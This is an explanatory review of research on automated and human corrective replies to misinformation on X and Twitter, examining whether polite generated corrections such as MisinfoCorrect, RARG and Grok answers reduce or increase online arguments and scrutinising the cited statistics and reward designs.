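# Automated replies to misinformation on social media, and whether they cause more arguments

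## What corrective replies are, and why they might start arguments

A corrective reply is a public reply telling the author of a social media post that a claim in it is false or misleading. Ordinary users write most of them. Researchers have also built programs that write them, and since March 2025 users of X (formerly Twitter) have been able to ask xAI's chatbot Grok, in a conversation, whether a post is true. Programs don't lose their temper, so their corrections might be calmer than people's. But programs can also produce very large numbers of corrections, each of which publicly tells someone they are wrong. Nobody can say in advance whether the result would be fewer arguments on social media or more.

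Corrective replies are one kind of counter-speech, which means answering harmful posts with speech instead of removing them. Counter-speech also includes replies to hate speech, and findings about those do not automatically apply to misinformation. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation*, He, Ahamad and Kumar (2023) point out that a reply to hate speech can do without evidence, but they want a reply to a false claim to include some. Researchers use the term social correction when one user corrects another, to distinguish it from correction by a platform or a professional fact-checker. X's Community Notes system falls somewhere in between. Users write notes on posts, and X displays a note once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The note appears beneath the post but is not a reply from a particular user, so the poster has no obvious person to argue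 with.

### One thread

He and colleagues collected tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from December 2020 to July 2021, along with the replies. One tweet began "It's not a vaccine, it's gene therapy" and then mentioned cloning and DNA editing. Another user answered, "You are born to speak nothing but lies."

The poster is the person who wrote the tweet, the corrector is the person who answered it, and bystanders are everyone who read the exchange and wrote nothing. Correctors often write for bystanders. He et al., summarising earlier experiments, hold that corrections most help the people who read misinformation, and that corrections are not expected to convince everyone. A corrector may therefore accept angering the poster if bystanders end up better informed.

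The researchers also asked college students to write better answers to the same tweets. One student's reply to the gene-therapy tweet began "Sorry to see you think in this way", explained how the mRNA vaccine works, and asked the poster not to repeat the misinformation. The program that He and colleagues trained produced a similar reply, which ended "Please stop this misinformation." Both replies are civil but still tell a stranger to stop spreading misinformation.

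### Three things that can go wrong

People who warn that corrections "backfire" may have any of three outcomes in mind.

Belief backfire means that a correction makes someone believe the false claim more strongly. For example, the poster might read the reply and become more certain that the vaccine is gene therapy. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how strongly they believe a claim.

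Behavioural backfire means that a correction makes the corrected person post more hostile or less reliable material afterwards, whatever they now believe about the original claim. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported this effect in a 2021 field experiment on Twitter. After another user corrected people for posting false political news, they shared more low-quality, partisan and toxic content. The paper by He and colleagues cites that experiment when discussing why people correct one another, but its paragraph on backfire covers only belief.

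A hostile exchange is a set of replies in which at least one person attacks another personally. Plain disagreement does not count. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, offers a workable test for attacks on the corrector. Insults, name-calling, dismissive labels and accusations about someone's intelligence or character count as attacks, but criticism of the argument or doubts about the evidence do not. The corrector can also be the attacker. The reply to the gene-therapy tweet was a personal attack, so that thread was hostile before the poster responded. Studies with too many replies to read by hand often use a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how rude or abusive a text is. The score is based on a message's wording and may not reflect whom the message is aimed at.

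The effects of a corrective reply can occur separately. A poster can accept the correction but swear at the person who made it, or ignore the reply and share worse misinformation the following week. Two bystanders can also argue with each other even if the poster never responds.

Researchers sometimes measure the reaction of a whole crowd. Seki, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire*, studied 109,170 Japanese posts on X about vaccine "shedding", the unsupported claim that vaccinated people give off substances that harm those around them. They looked for "diffusion-level backfire", their term for a rise in anti-vaccine reposting after a correction. After three medical societies publicly denied the claim in October 2024, anti-vaccine reposting fell more sharply than pro-vaccine reposting. The societies addressed the public at large, so the result is weak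 evidence of how one person reacts to a reply under their own post.

### The evidence on belief backfire

The fear of belief backfire comes largely from a 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They ran five experiments in which undergraduates read mock news articles quoting a politician's dubious claim, for instance about the war in Iraq. Some versions included a correction. In two experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among participants already inclined to hold it. Many readers took this as a general law. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, objected to that reading, pointing out that the other three experiments had shown no such effect and that later research suggested backfire was "extremely rare in practice".

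Large follow-up studies have mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three survey experiments on subjects where they thought backfire was likely. In one, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando and showed some of them evidence for or against gun control. Those who changed their views generally moved towards the evidence, even when it contradicted their earlier views.

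Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, suggest why earlier studies may have found a backfire effect that was not there. In two experiments, 920 people rated how strongly they believed 21 false claims. About half read corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. No claim backfired more among people who read corrections than among those who did not. Claims seemed to backfire more when people's ratings of them were less reliable, with a correlation between backfire rate and reliability of −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. When answers are unstable, some people will rate a claim higher the second time whatever they have read in between, and a study with no control group can mistake this for backfire.

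Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, questioned 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa before and after the 2024 Paris Olympics, using false claims that had circulated about the Games. They found no evidence of belief backfire, in which a correction strengthens belief in the false claim (the standardised difference was 0.048, close to zero). However, people who had seen a claim debunked were slightly more likely to think that others believed it (an effect of 0.125).

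Results like these cannot show that belief backfire never happens, and Guess and Coppock are careful about this. Simplifying their notation a little, the effect of a correction on person *i* is

τᵢ = Yᵢ(correction) − Yᵢ(no correction),

the belief that person would report after reading the correction minus the belief they would report without it. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person at the same time, so an experiment can estimate only the average effect over a group. If that average has the wrong sign, at least some people backfired. If it has the right sign, a minority may still have backfired unseen. Some researchers continue to defend the effect as genuine, and Wack and colleagues cite a study in which fact-checks from political opponents were more likely to backfire. That exception deserves attention, since a reply on X can easily come from the other side of a political dispute.

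Even a complete answer about belief would not tell us whether corrections cause behavioural backfire or hostile exchanges. In these experiments, people read a correction privately and then answered questions. Nobody contradicted them under their own name or in front of an audience, and they had no corrector to argue with. Someone might readily concede a point on a questionnaire that they would fight over in front of their followers. *Corrective or Backfire* (2024), a study of how users respond to social correction, similarly describes existing work as mostly simulated experiments that neglect cases where ordinary users do the correcting.

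### How a generated reply reaches a thread

A reply generator is a program that takes a post as input and writes a corrective reply. That reply can reach the thread in three ways, which differ in who decides to post it and whose name appears above it.

With a drafting tool, a person reads the generated text and chooses whether to post it under their own name. The tool that He and colleagues imagine is a web portal, or an interface for other software, where a user pastes in a false post and gets back one or more suggested replies. Bystanders see one person correcting another and may not know that a program supplied the words.

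An automated account posts generated replies to people who did not ask for them, without a human choosing each one. He et al. call bot-generated and template-based replies ineffective, arguing that they are not tailored to the person or the claim. That objection is about the quality of the text, though, and a generator that writes a relevant reply for a drafting tool could write the same one for an automated account.

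A summoned assistant is a platform's chatbot that replies in a thread when a user tags it, and Grok is the main example. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 pairs of requests and answers from Grok's first months on X, March to May 2025. Users made 79.8% of the requests as replies in existing threads. They asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8% of requests, and meant to harass someone in only 0.4%. Grok's answers usually reached small audiences.

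Requests to Grok often don't lead to a correction. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled "is this true?" requests from January and February 2026. Among the posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok's verdict was true for 40.0%, false for 37.9% and mixed for 20.0%, and it gave no verdict for the rest. An answer is a corrective reply only if Grok finds the post false or misleading. Some users tag Grok to mock the poster, while others, Caramancion suggests, may do so to avoid contradicting the poster themselves. The poster can argue with either the user who asked or the chatbot that answered.

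### The argument that polite machines will calm things down

MisinfoCorrect, a reply generator developed by He and colleagues, is trained to be polite as well as accurate. Near the end of their paper, they raise the possibility that people using generated replies could start online arguments. They answer in two sentences that ordinary users already write 96% of corrective replies, that two in three of those replies are rude, and that their program has a "lower chance of leading to online fights" because it writes politely. Both figures come from an earlier study of pandemic tweets, which shares several authors with theirs.

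The reasoning needs more steps than the paper spells out. Written in full, it runs:

1. Ordinary users already write 96% of corrective replies.
2. Two in three of their replies are rude.
3. The generator's replies are polite.
4. *Unstated:* politeness prevents fights, so a polite correction is less likely than a rude one to set off a hostile exchange.
5. *Unstated:* generated replies replace rude ones and do not add to them.
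6. *Unstated:* readers treat a machine's reply as they would treat the same reply from a person.
7. Therefore the generator makes online fights less likely.

The paper by He and colleagues comes closest to stating the politeness premise. They write that uncivil corrections can lead to arguments, and they list politeness among the properties of a good reply because it helps to "avoid possible backfire". Later projects adopted the idea. *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* (2024) defines politeness as considerate language that "respectfully counters misinformation and avoids backfire", so the definition includes the effect that politeness is meant to have. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (2025) includes a final step in which a language model rewrites each draft to be more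 polite without dropping any facts. In such passages, "backfire" can mean that someone clings to a false belief or that the poster gets angry, and the case for politeness may not be equally good for both.

The replacement premise is easier to overlook, because the conclusion can be read in two ways. "Lower chance" might mean only that one generated reply is less likely to start a fight than one rude human reply, and for that the replacement premise is unnecessary. But the objection concerned the effect of using the generator, and to answer it the total number of fights has to fall. Suppose a rude human reply starts a hostile exchange with probability *a*, and a polite generated one with probability *c*. If the generator replaces *R* rude replies and adds *N* new ones, the expected number of hostile exchanges changes by

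*N* · *c* − *R* · (*a* − *c*).

The replacement premise is that automated replies only take the place of rude human ones, so *N*, the number of additional replies, is zero. The other two unstated premises are that politeness lowers the risk of a hostile exchange and that it still does so when a machine writes the reply. Together they make *c*, the average number of hostile exchanges per polite automated reply, smaller than *a*, the average per rude reply. With invented values of 0.3 for *a* and 0.1 for *c*, each replacement prevents 0.2 hostile exchanges on average and each additional polite reply causes 0.1, so the benefit disappears once the generator adds two new replies for every one it replaces.

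How much the argument depends on each premise also varies with how the reply is posted. He and colleagues meant their program for people "who voluntarily and proactively already counter misinformation", so its drafts are at least intended to replace replies those people would have written themselves. An automated account replaces a rude reply only if someone sees that the account has already answered and decides not to reply. Readers' attitude to machines hardly matters when a reply appears under a human name, but anyone who reads an answer from Grok knows a machine wrote it. He and colleagues left deployment to future work, so they predicted the "lower chance" before any poster had received one of the program's replies.

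## Who corrects misinformation now, and how politely

He and colleagues report that ordinary users write 96% of corrective replies and that two in three of those replies are rude. They credit both figures to *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (Micallef, He and colleagues, 2020). The 96% appears in that paper, but it doesn't match the paper's own counts and isn't about replies. Micallef and colleagues never counted how many tweets were rude.

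### The 96%

Micallef and colleagues picked two subjects on which fact-checkers had published many verdicts. One was fake cures for COVID-19, such as garlic, ginger and salt. The other was the theory that 5G technology spread the virus, or that 5G radiation was the real cause of illness. They searched for tweets posted between 21 January and 20 May 2020 that contained keywords for the virus and for one of these subjects. After removing retweets and non-English tweets, they had 155,468 tweets from 105,772 users.

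Two of the researchers labelled 4,800 tweets by hand as misinformation, refutation or irrelevant, and the team trained a classifier on these to label the rest. Its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the tweets in a category and wrongly includes few others, ranged from about 0.7 to 0.8, so a fair number of the labels are wrong. To identify professional fact-checkers, the team listed the Twitter accounts of fact-checking organisations and kept only tweets that linked to a verdict on one of 89 false claims. They counted anyone else who refuted a claim as a "concerned citizen".

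| Type of tweet | 5G | Fake cures | Sum of the two | Total as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 24,606 | 8,631 | 33,237 | 33,237 |
| Refutation by citizens | 26,229 | 8,184 | 34,413 | 33,413 |
| Refutation by professional fact-checkers | 272 | 169 | 441 | 441 |
| Irrelevant | 46,176 | 41,201 | 87,377 | 87,377 |
| All | 97,283 | 58,185 | 155,468 | 155,468 |

The printed total for citizens is probably a typing error, since the grand total only adds up with 34,413. With either number, citizens wrote 98.7% of the refuting tweets. Micallef and colleagues don't explain how they got 96%. They report that 4% of the links in citizens' tweets led to fact-checking sites, and somebody may have subtracted that from 100, but this is a guess.

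The difference between 96% and 98.7% matters less than what the researchers counted. Their "citizens" include everyone who is not a fact-checking organisation, so a newspaper or a health ministry tweeting that garlic doesn't cure COVID-19 would count. Citizens who refuted fake cures had 40,295 followers on average, which suggests some accounts were very large. Many of the tweets were not replies. One of the paper's examples begins "how do some people seriously believe that coronavirus is not a virus" and addresses nobody in particular. The keyword search would also miss many real replies, because people answering a post seldom repeat its subject. The answer to the gene-therapy tweet, for example, was "You are born to speak nothing but lies", which mentions neither the virus nor the vaccine.

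It is still very likely that ordinary users write nearly all corrective replies, because professional fact-checkers rarely answer individual posters. But neither 96% nor 98.7% measures their share. *Angry but Accurate* (Choi, 2026) repeats the older figure six years later, but correctly limits it to COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter.

### How "no link" turned into "rude"

Micallef and colleagues called the citizens' tweets evidence-based if they had a link and opinion-based if they didn't, and 67% were opinion-based. This test of evidence is strict enough that one of their examples of an opinion-based tweet passes on a newspaper's list of remedies that have no effect on the virus.

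In the 2020 study, opinion-based tweets contained significantly more swear words than the others and used "you" more often, which the researchers took as a sign of confrontation. Two-thirds of the tweets had no link, and those tweets were ruder on average. He et al. merged these findings into the statement that two out of three posts are rude and don't use fact-checking evidence. Kumar (2023), in *Advances in AI for web integrity, equity, and well-being*, summarises the 2020 result in the same way, despite having co-written both papers.

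We can learn little about how many tweets are rude from an average difference between groups. Suppose two-thirds of tweets had no link, and one in five of these contained an insult, compared with one in twenty of the tweets with a link. Tweets without a link would be much ruder on average, but only 15% of all the tweets would contain an insult.

Micallef and colleagues also used software to score the politeness of tweets from their wording. On fake cures, misinformation scored as more polite than the tweets refuting it. Professional fact-checkers also scored low, which the researchers attributed to their short, formal sentences. A tweet can therefore score low because it lacks pleasantries, even if it isn't insulting. It is also easier to sound friendly when recommending ginger than when telling someone it doesn't work.

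### What people found when they read the replies

He and colleagues counted rude replies themselves, in the paper that gives the two-in-three figure. They began with tweets containing one of four false claims about vaccines: that Bill Gates was using them to depopulate the world or to make money, that they contained microchips, that they caused infertility, and that they altered DNA. They found 11,970 replies to 798 such tweets. A classifier picked out 2,852 that seemed to express disbelief, and the researchers read these and kept the 754 that countered the claim. Two students then judged each reply's tone and whether it contained evidence.

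Of 754 replies, 288 (38%) were judged rude, 415 (55%) neutral and 51 (7%) polite. No evidence was found in 573 (76%), even though any supporting words counted as evidence, with or without a link. In 22% of the replies, there was no explicit rejection of either the claim or the person making it.

This is the best available count of tone in actual corrective replies, but it covers only 754 replies from 238 threads, all about vaccines. The classifier found about 69% of the relevant replies in tests, and nobody knows whether those it missed were politer or ruder. The students agreed on 78% of labels in a trial batch of 50 replies, so the line between neutral and rude is partly subjective. These limits would not easily explain the gap between 38% and 67%. He and colleagues' table contradicts the figure in their abstract, and they later trained their program on these replies.

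Larger studies have had to rely on software to judge tone. Miyazaki, Uchiba and colleagues (2022), in *This is Fake News*, collected about 1.25 million direct replies to false or unreliable tweets about COVID-19 and classified 44.8% as debunking. Debunking responses, which here include quote tweets as well as replies, had a median toxicity score of 0.411, against 0.116 for other responses. The method created some of this gap, because under the labelling instructions, insulting the tweet's author counted as debunking, with "You are mad, liar" given as an example. Many of the other responses were also friendly, with "thank" and "love" as typical words.

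Corrections seem milder when compared with the misinformation itself than with other replies to it. Choi's paper is the newest large count, although its tweets date from 2020 and 2021. A model sorted 264,737 tweets into 195,922 that supported a false claim about COVID-19 and 68,815 that opposed one. Opposing tweets scored slightly higher for anger, disgust and sadness. In a random pair with one tweet from each side, the opposing tweet would be angrier about 55% of the time. Choi also compared seven kinds of toxicity, including insults and threats, and the gap between the sides was less than half as large for each of them as for anger. The tweets weren't limited to replies, so the result isn't directly comparable with the one from Miyazaki and colleagues. Together, though, the two results suggest that people who correct misinformation are much ruder than others who reply to it and about as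 rude as the people who spread it.

*Ridiculing the “tinfoil hats”* (Johansen, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2022) examined Danish tweets about facemasks from February to November 2020 and found mockery on both sides. Only 471 of 9,345 tweets and retweets concerned misinformation, and these contained 218 different texts. Of the texts rejecting misinformation, 62% mocked or stigmatised the people who believed it, 28% argued against the claim and 10% criticised newspaper articles. People spreading misinformation joked less often, but some called those who followed the rules "lemmings" or "selfish boomers".

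Most of the Danish mockers were talking about the believers rather than to them. Johansen and colleagues think the mockers were entertaining their own followers and raising their own standing. A joke about tinfoil hats may still offend someone who sees it, but it isn't a corrective reply. A tool that generates polite replies is unlikely to replace such jokes, because the people making them aren't trying to persuade the other side.

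### Who corrects, and who keeps quiet

Most false tweets never receive a correction. Miyazaki and colleagues found that 14.9% of 10,190 tweets that earlier researchers had confirmed as false had a debunking reply. Among 333,470 tweets linking to unreliable websites, the share was 3.2%. The main reason is that few of these tweets got any replies. Of the confirmed false tweets that did, 69% had at least one debunking reply.

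People tend to correct misinformation where there is already a conversation, often a heated one. Ma, He and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter*, collected almost 2 million direct replies to vaccine misinformation and classified 34.65% as countering it, again counting insults. Among tweets with a similar number of replies, those with the highest share of countering replies contained about twice as many angry words as those with the lowest share, and 23.1% more of the phrasing that the software classifies as impolite. Some of the rudeness in corrections may therefore be a response to rudeness in the post. A program that replied to every false post would also reach the calmer ones that people now leave alone, and nobody has measured how the people who write those posts react to being corrected.

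The most active correctors are often partisans. Miyazaki and colleagues mapped who followed whom among the accounts that debunked most often. About half belonged to a conservative cluster and 41% to a liberal one, with few connections between the two. Words such as "maga", "liberal" and "democrat" were typical of the profiles of people who had debunked more than three times. Even a mildly worded reply from such an account can look like an attack from the other party.

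Many other people see false posts and say nothing. Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Social Correction on Social Media*, showed 150 students at an Australian university 20 tweets, half of them true, and let them comment. The students judged posts false more often than true, yet they wrote relatively fewer comments disputing posts than endorsing them. Their disputes were more often right than their endorsements. The researchers had predicted this caution because people who contradict others in public may look like troublemakers, and look worse if they are wrong.

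In *A path forward on online misinformation mitigation based on current user behavior*, King, Phillips and Carley (2025) surveyed 1,010 Americans who use social media at least weekly. What respondents said they did about misinformation differed from what they thought users should do. They also said they were more likely to step in when the poster was someone close to them than when it was an acquaintance or a stranger. On X, where replies to strangers are routine, the people who write corrections are probably more confrontational than the general public.

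People often leave misinformation unchallenged because they fear the consequences. Gurgun, Noman and colleagues describe British research in which people expected that challenging misinformation would damage relationships, cause embarrassment and probably fail. Gurgun and colleagues consider these expectations exaggerated. Even the volunteers interviewed for *Sharing Reliable COVID-19 Information and Countering Misinformation*, who spread reliable information, most often ignored the misinformation they saw, some because they thought correcting it was a waste of time and others to avoid controversy. Respondents in *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media* also described reporting, muting or blocking the poster. Caramancion notes that people who reply and receive abuse have a further reason to stop.

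*User experiences and needs when responding to misinformation on social media* (Malhotra, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the burden on people who correct misinformation. It draws on interviews with 29 people, many of whom dealt with misinformation regularly as researchers, moderators or health communicators. The interviewees described the time it took to check a claim and write a convincing answer. One said that trying to respond to everything would be "an intolerable burden", and another had tired of being "the hall monitor" and stopped. They also described the effort of controlling their own feelings. Some put further effort into listening, asking questions and keeping a gentle tone, to have any chance of persuading a stranger.

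A generator could take over this work, and the interviewees liked parts of the idea. Malhotra and colleagues showed some of them a mock-up of a tool that would assess a post and advise on a reply. The interviewees wanted help finding sources, and suggestions suited to their relationship with the poster. They were more doubtful about ready-made text, and one felt it would be "disingenuous" to paste in a sentence expressing empathy. Malhotra and colleagues warn that a tool that encourages people to respond exposes more of them to harassment.

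That warning bears on the premise that generated replies only replace rude ones. Such a tool would most likely appeal to people who find politeness tiring or who now stay silent. Many people who write rude replies do so easily and may enjoy it. If the tool mainly attracts the first group, most of its replies will be additional corrections.

### The baseline for a generator

With the corrected figures, He and colleagues could expect a smaller gain even if every generated reply replaced a human one. Of 100 human replies like those they coded, about 38 would be rude, compared with 67 under their two-in-three figure. If the risk of starting a hostile exchange is 0.3 for a rude reply and 0.1 for a polite one, the invented values used earlier, replacing all 100 would prevent 7.6 hostile exchanges instead of 13.4. This assumes that neutral replies start no more fights than polite ones. The generator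 could then add 76 new replies before the benefit disappeared, instead of 134.

The risks may also be lower than in that example. In *Corrective or Backfire*, only 34,765 of 254,779 replies countering false tweets, or 13.6%, received any answer. That share is probably too high for Twitter as a whole, because the researchers kept only false tweets whose threads contained such answers. Replacing a rude correction with a polite one would remove the corrector's own hostility, but it could prevent a longer fight only in the minority of threads where somebody would have written back.

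## How a program is trained to write a polite correction

MisinfoCorrect learned to write polite corrections from example replies and from classifiers that graded its attempts. To train it, He et al. had to score politeness numerically, and later projects have borrowed their data and scoring method. The program is primitive by the standards of 2026. He et al. built it on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a current chatbot can write a courteous correction from a one-line instruction.

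### The examples

The 754 real replies that He and colleagues had collected from Twitter were poor examples, since only 51 were polite. In March 2022 they recruited 20 engineering students and kept the 17 who were fluent in English, knew about online misinformation and had seen someone debunk it. Each student received written guidance, some of the better Twitter replies as examples, and up to 50 false tweets to answer. After throwing out 90 replies that had none of the qualities they wanted, the researchers had 591 left, or about 35 per student.

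The researchers trained the program on all 591 replies, together with the Twitter replies that were polite, gave evidence or refuted the tweet. A Twitter reply had to meet only one of these criteria, and it counted as refuting the tweet if it rejected either the claim or the person making it. An insult such as "You are born to speak nothing but lies" could therefore be in the training data, even though the program was meant to write polite replies.

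The students' replies made the program much more polite. Bing He and colleagues started from DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. After further training on the Twitter replies alone, its replies averaged 0.762 on a politeness scale from 0 to 1. Adding the replies written by 17 engineering students raised the average to 0.874, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.915. Nearly three-quarters of the total gain came when the students' replies were added. However, the gain can't be divided cleanly between the two steps, because reinforcement learning without the students' replies also raised the score, from 0.762 to 0.854.

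### The reward

In reinforcement learning, a program makes an attempt, receives a numerical reward for it, and changes so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. MisinfoCorrect's reward has five parts:

- *Politeness*: a classifier reads the reply and estimates how polite it is.
- *Refutation*: a classifier reads the post and the reply together and estimates whether the reply rejects the post.
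- *Evidence*: a classifier, again reading both, estimates whether the reply gives supporting reasons. The reply needs no link, because He and colleagues expect few readers to click on one.
- *Fluency*: GPT-2 calculates how probable the wording is as English.
- *Relevance*: the program measures how close the reply is in meaning to the post.

All three classifiers are versions of BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt to sort texts into categories. The total reward is a weighted sum,

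*r* = α · politeness + β · refutation + γ · evidence + θ · fluency + λ · relevance,

in which the five weights set how much each part counts. Training then adjusts the program to reduce the loss,

loss = −*r* · log *p*(reply | post),

where *p*(reply | post) is the probability that the program, given this post, writes exactly this reply.

Suppose the program gives a reply a probability of 0.01, which is far too high for a whole reply but keeps the arithmetic simple. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6. The loss is the reward times the negative of this logarithm, so a reward of 2.5 gives a loss of 11.5 and a reward of 1.0 gives a loss of 4.6. Making the reply more probable reduces the loss in both cases, but the training adjustment is two and a half times as strong with the higher reward. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so replies with low rewards become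 less probable as those with high rewards become more probable.

The value of *r* is calculated only from the text of the post and the reply, so it would not change if the reply made the poster furious. Other researchers have trained generators on what happens later in the thread.

The classifiers also have problems of their own. He and colleagues report the same precision (0.8864) and recall (0.9512) for the politeness classifier and the evidence classifier, but different F1 scores: 0.8001 for politeness and 0.9176 for evidence. Precision is the share of the replies a classifier picks out that really belong in the category, and recall is the share of the replies in the category that it finds. F1 follows from the two:

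F1 = 2 · 0.8864 · 0.9512 / (0.8864 + 0.9512) ≈ 0.918.

That fits the evidence classifier, so at least one of the politeness figures is wrong. Somebody probably copied two numbers into the wrong line. If 0.8001 is the correct F1 score, the politeness classifier was noticeably worse than the evidence classifier. The error matters because He and colleagues used the politeness classifier both to reward the program and to measure how polite it had become.

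The evidence classifier has a different weakness. He et al. trained it on 573 replies with evidence and 573 without. Exactly 573 Twitter replies lacked evidence. Only 181 Twitter replies had evidence, so the other 392 positive examples must have come from the students. A classifier could do well on such data partly by distinguishing students from Twitter users, and a program rewarded by it would learn to write like a student.

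### What politeness costs

He and colleagues also trained versions of the program with one reward at a time. The last column below adds up the other three.

| Version | Politeness | Refutation | Evidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.693 | 2.398 |
| Politeness reward only | 0.953 | 0.724 | 0.627 | 2.304 |
| Refutation reward only | 0.794 | 0.968 | 0.623 | 2.385 |
| Evidence reward only | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.753 | 2.431 |
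| All rewards | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.723 | 2.567 |

Rewarding only politeness raised the politeness score from 0.874 to 0.953 but lowered refutation from 0.831 to 0.724 and relevance from 0.930 to 0.877. The simplest explanation is that the program became more polite by not telling people they were wrong. Rewarding only refutation raised refutation to 0.968 and lowered politeness to 0.794. Both versions had a lower total score than the program with no rewards.

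Combining the rewards raised the sum of the refutation, politeness and evidence scores by 0.169. Refutation accounts for 0.099 of that, politeness for 0.040 and evidence for 0.030. The biggest change was that the program rejected false claims more plainly, although He and colleagues present it as a more polite corrector. If posters get angry because they are told in public that they are wrong, the full program might provoke them more than the version without rewards, even though it scores higher on politeness.

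The sum is a crude measure because it gives politeness and evidence equal weight. The scores also come from the same classifiers that supplied the rewards in training, so the program can learn phrases that raise its scores without making the reply any better for a human reader.

### "Please stop this misinformation"

MisinfoCorrect's answer to the gene-therapy tweet begins "This is not true." It then explains that the vaccine "has nothing to do with cloning or DNA" and uses mRNA, and ends "Please stop this misinformation."

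The reply is civil, but it opens with a flat contradiction. When the researchers labelled tweets by hand, they defined polite as "having a soft and friendly tone", and few people would describe this reply that way. In one description of their training data, He et al. also group neutral replies with polite ones, so a high politeness score may mean little more than that a reply isn't rude. The phrase probably comes from the students, one of whom had ended a reply with "Please do not say the misinformation again." Experiments can test how posters react to this tone, but politeness theory gives reasons to expect that "please" won't soften an accusation much.

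He and colleagues asked ten people, recruited in the same way as the students, to judge the program's replies. Each saw 30 false posts with two replies and picked the better one "when countering the misinformation post". Two people judged every pair, and the researchers discarded the pairs on which they disagreed. The judges preferred MisinfoCorrect to the real Twitter reply in 76% of the remaining 46 pairs. When MisinfoCorrect was compared with DialoGPT, the same model without the rewards, the judges preferred MisinfoCorrect in 15 of 41 pairs and DialoGPT in 11, and rated the other 15 equal. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. So people clearly preferred the trained program's replies to those of ordinary Twitter users, but the reward training may have added little that they could notice. The judges were asked about countering misinformation, and someone could find a reply effective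 without wanting to receive it.

### Looking things up

MisinfoCorrect cannot look anything up, so its only facts about vaccines are those it learned from its training examples. The obvious improvement was retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives what it finds to the language model along with the post. *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* describes RARG, a system of this kind built by a team at the University of Illinois.

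RARG searches the titles and abstracts of 1.1 million academic articles about COVID-19. A keyword search picks out 20 articles, and a model trained to judge relevance ranks them. The top three or five go into the prompt of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which is told to decide whether the claim is valid and explain why. The team trained Llama 2 on He and colleagues' data and then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward that added up scores for refutation, factuality, politeness and relevance. A penalty kept the model from changing too much. In a separate test of the search step, the article that human annotators had chosen came first for 51% of claims and was among the first five for 75%, so for the other quarter it would not have reached the language model.

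RARG's replies averaged 0.989 for politeness, against 0.927 for MisinfoCorrect on the same test. GPT-3.5 scored 0.987 without special training for the task, so politeness was no longer the difficult part. GPT-3.5 did much worse than RARG on refutation, scoring 0.857 against 0.965. The researchers attributed this to GPT-3.5 mistaking false claims for true ones.

The sample replies suggest that some of those mistakes were RARG's. One test post complained that the Trump administration was rolling back environmental protections while studies were linking air pollution to deaths from COVID-19. Researchers had published such studies, and GPT-3.5 pointed this out, but the team counted its answer as an error. RARG's answer said that air pollution "has nothing to do with the mortality rate" and ended, like MisinfoCorrect's, "Please stop this misinformation." Another post made fun of people who say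 nobody should live in fear of the virus but are afraid of the vaccine. RARG told its author that the vaccine is "well tested and safe", which the author almost certainly believed already. Correcting someone who isn't wrong seems likely to start an argument even if the correction is polite, and a politeness score doesn't detect this problem.

MisinfoCorrect answered the air-pollution post with remarks about vaccines and mRNA. Even so, its replies to that set of claims averaged 0.970 for politeness and 0.955 for refutation, slightly above RARG's 0.951 for refutation. Only the relevance score, 0.636 against RARG's 0.805, showed that a reply could read like a polite correction without addressing what the post said.

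*Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (Xu, Zhang and Deng, 2025) describes MisMitiFact, a system meant to catch factual errors in the first draft of a reply. Three small models check the draft against the evidence, one for numbers, one for names and one for staying on topic. In the paper's example, a politician claimed that 122,000 Australians were sleeping rough. That was the total number of homeless people, of whom 7,636 were sleeping rough. The first draft got this right but gave the share of men among the homeless as 66%. The number checker flagged the error, and the model rewrote the reply with the correct figure, 57%.

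Xu and colleagues also rebuilt MisinfoCorrect on newer models and tested it with and without evidence in the prompt. On health claims, using an open model called Vicuna, its overall score rose from 0.683 without evidence to 0.844 with it, slightly above MisMitiFact's 0.838. Most of the benefit therefore came from supplying the facts. The three checkers mainly saved time, since they handled about 5.6 times as many drafts per second as a large model reviewing its own work. Xu and colleagues wanted that speed for "large-scale misinformation mitigation", which means posting many more replies, but they did not measure how polite the replies were.

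### Empathy and reading level

Russo, Kaszefski-Yaschuk and colleagues (2023) worked on how a reply sounds to the person reading it. In *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation*, they started with 1,838 claims and verdicts from the fact-checking organisation Full Fact. They had a language model rewrite each claim as a tweet, then as tweets by people feeling anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. They then had the model rephrase the fact-checker's verdict as a polite reply to each tweet, instructing it to "Be empathetic and apolitical."

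Two people edited the results, and the replies needed far more editing than the tweets. The model kept using phrases such as "I understand your concern about..." and often ended by urging the reader to campaign for something. The editors toned down these appeals in case they sounded partisan, and made all the replies sound as though one person had written them. The finished collection has about 12,000 pairs of tweets and replies.

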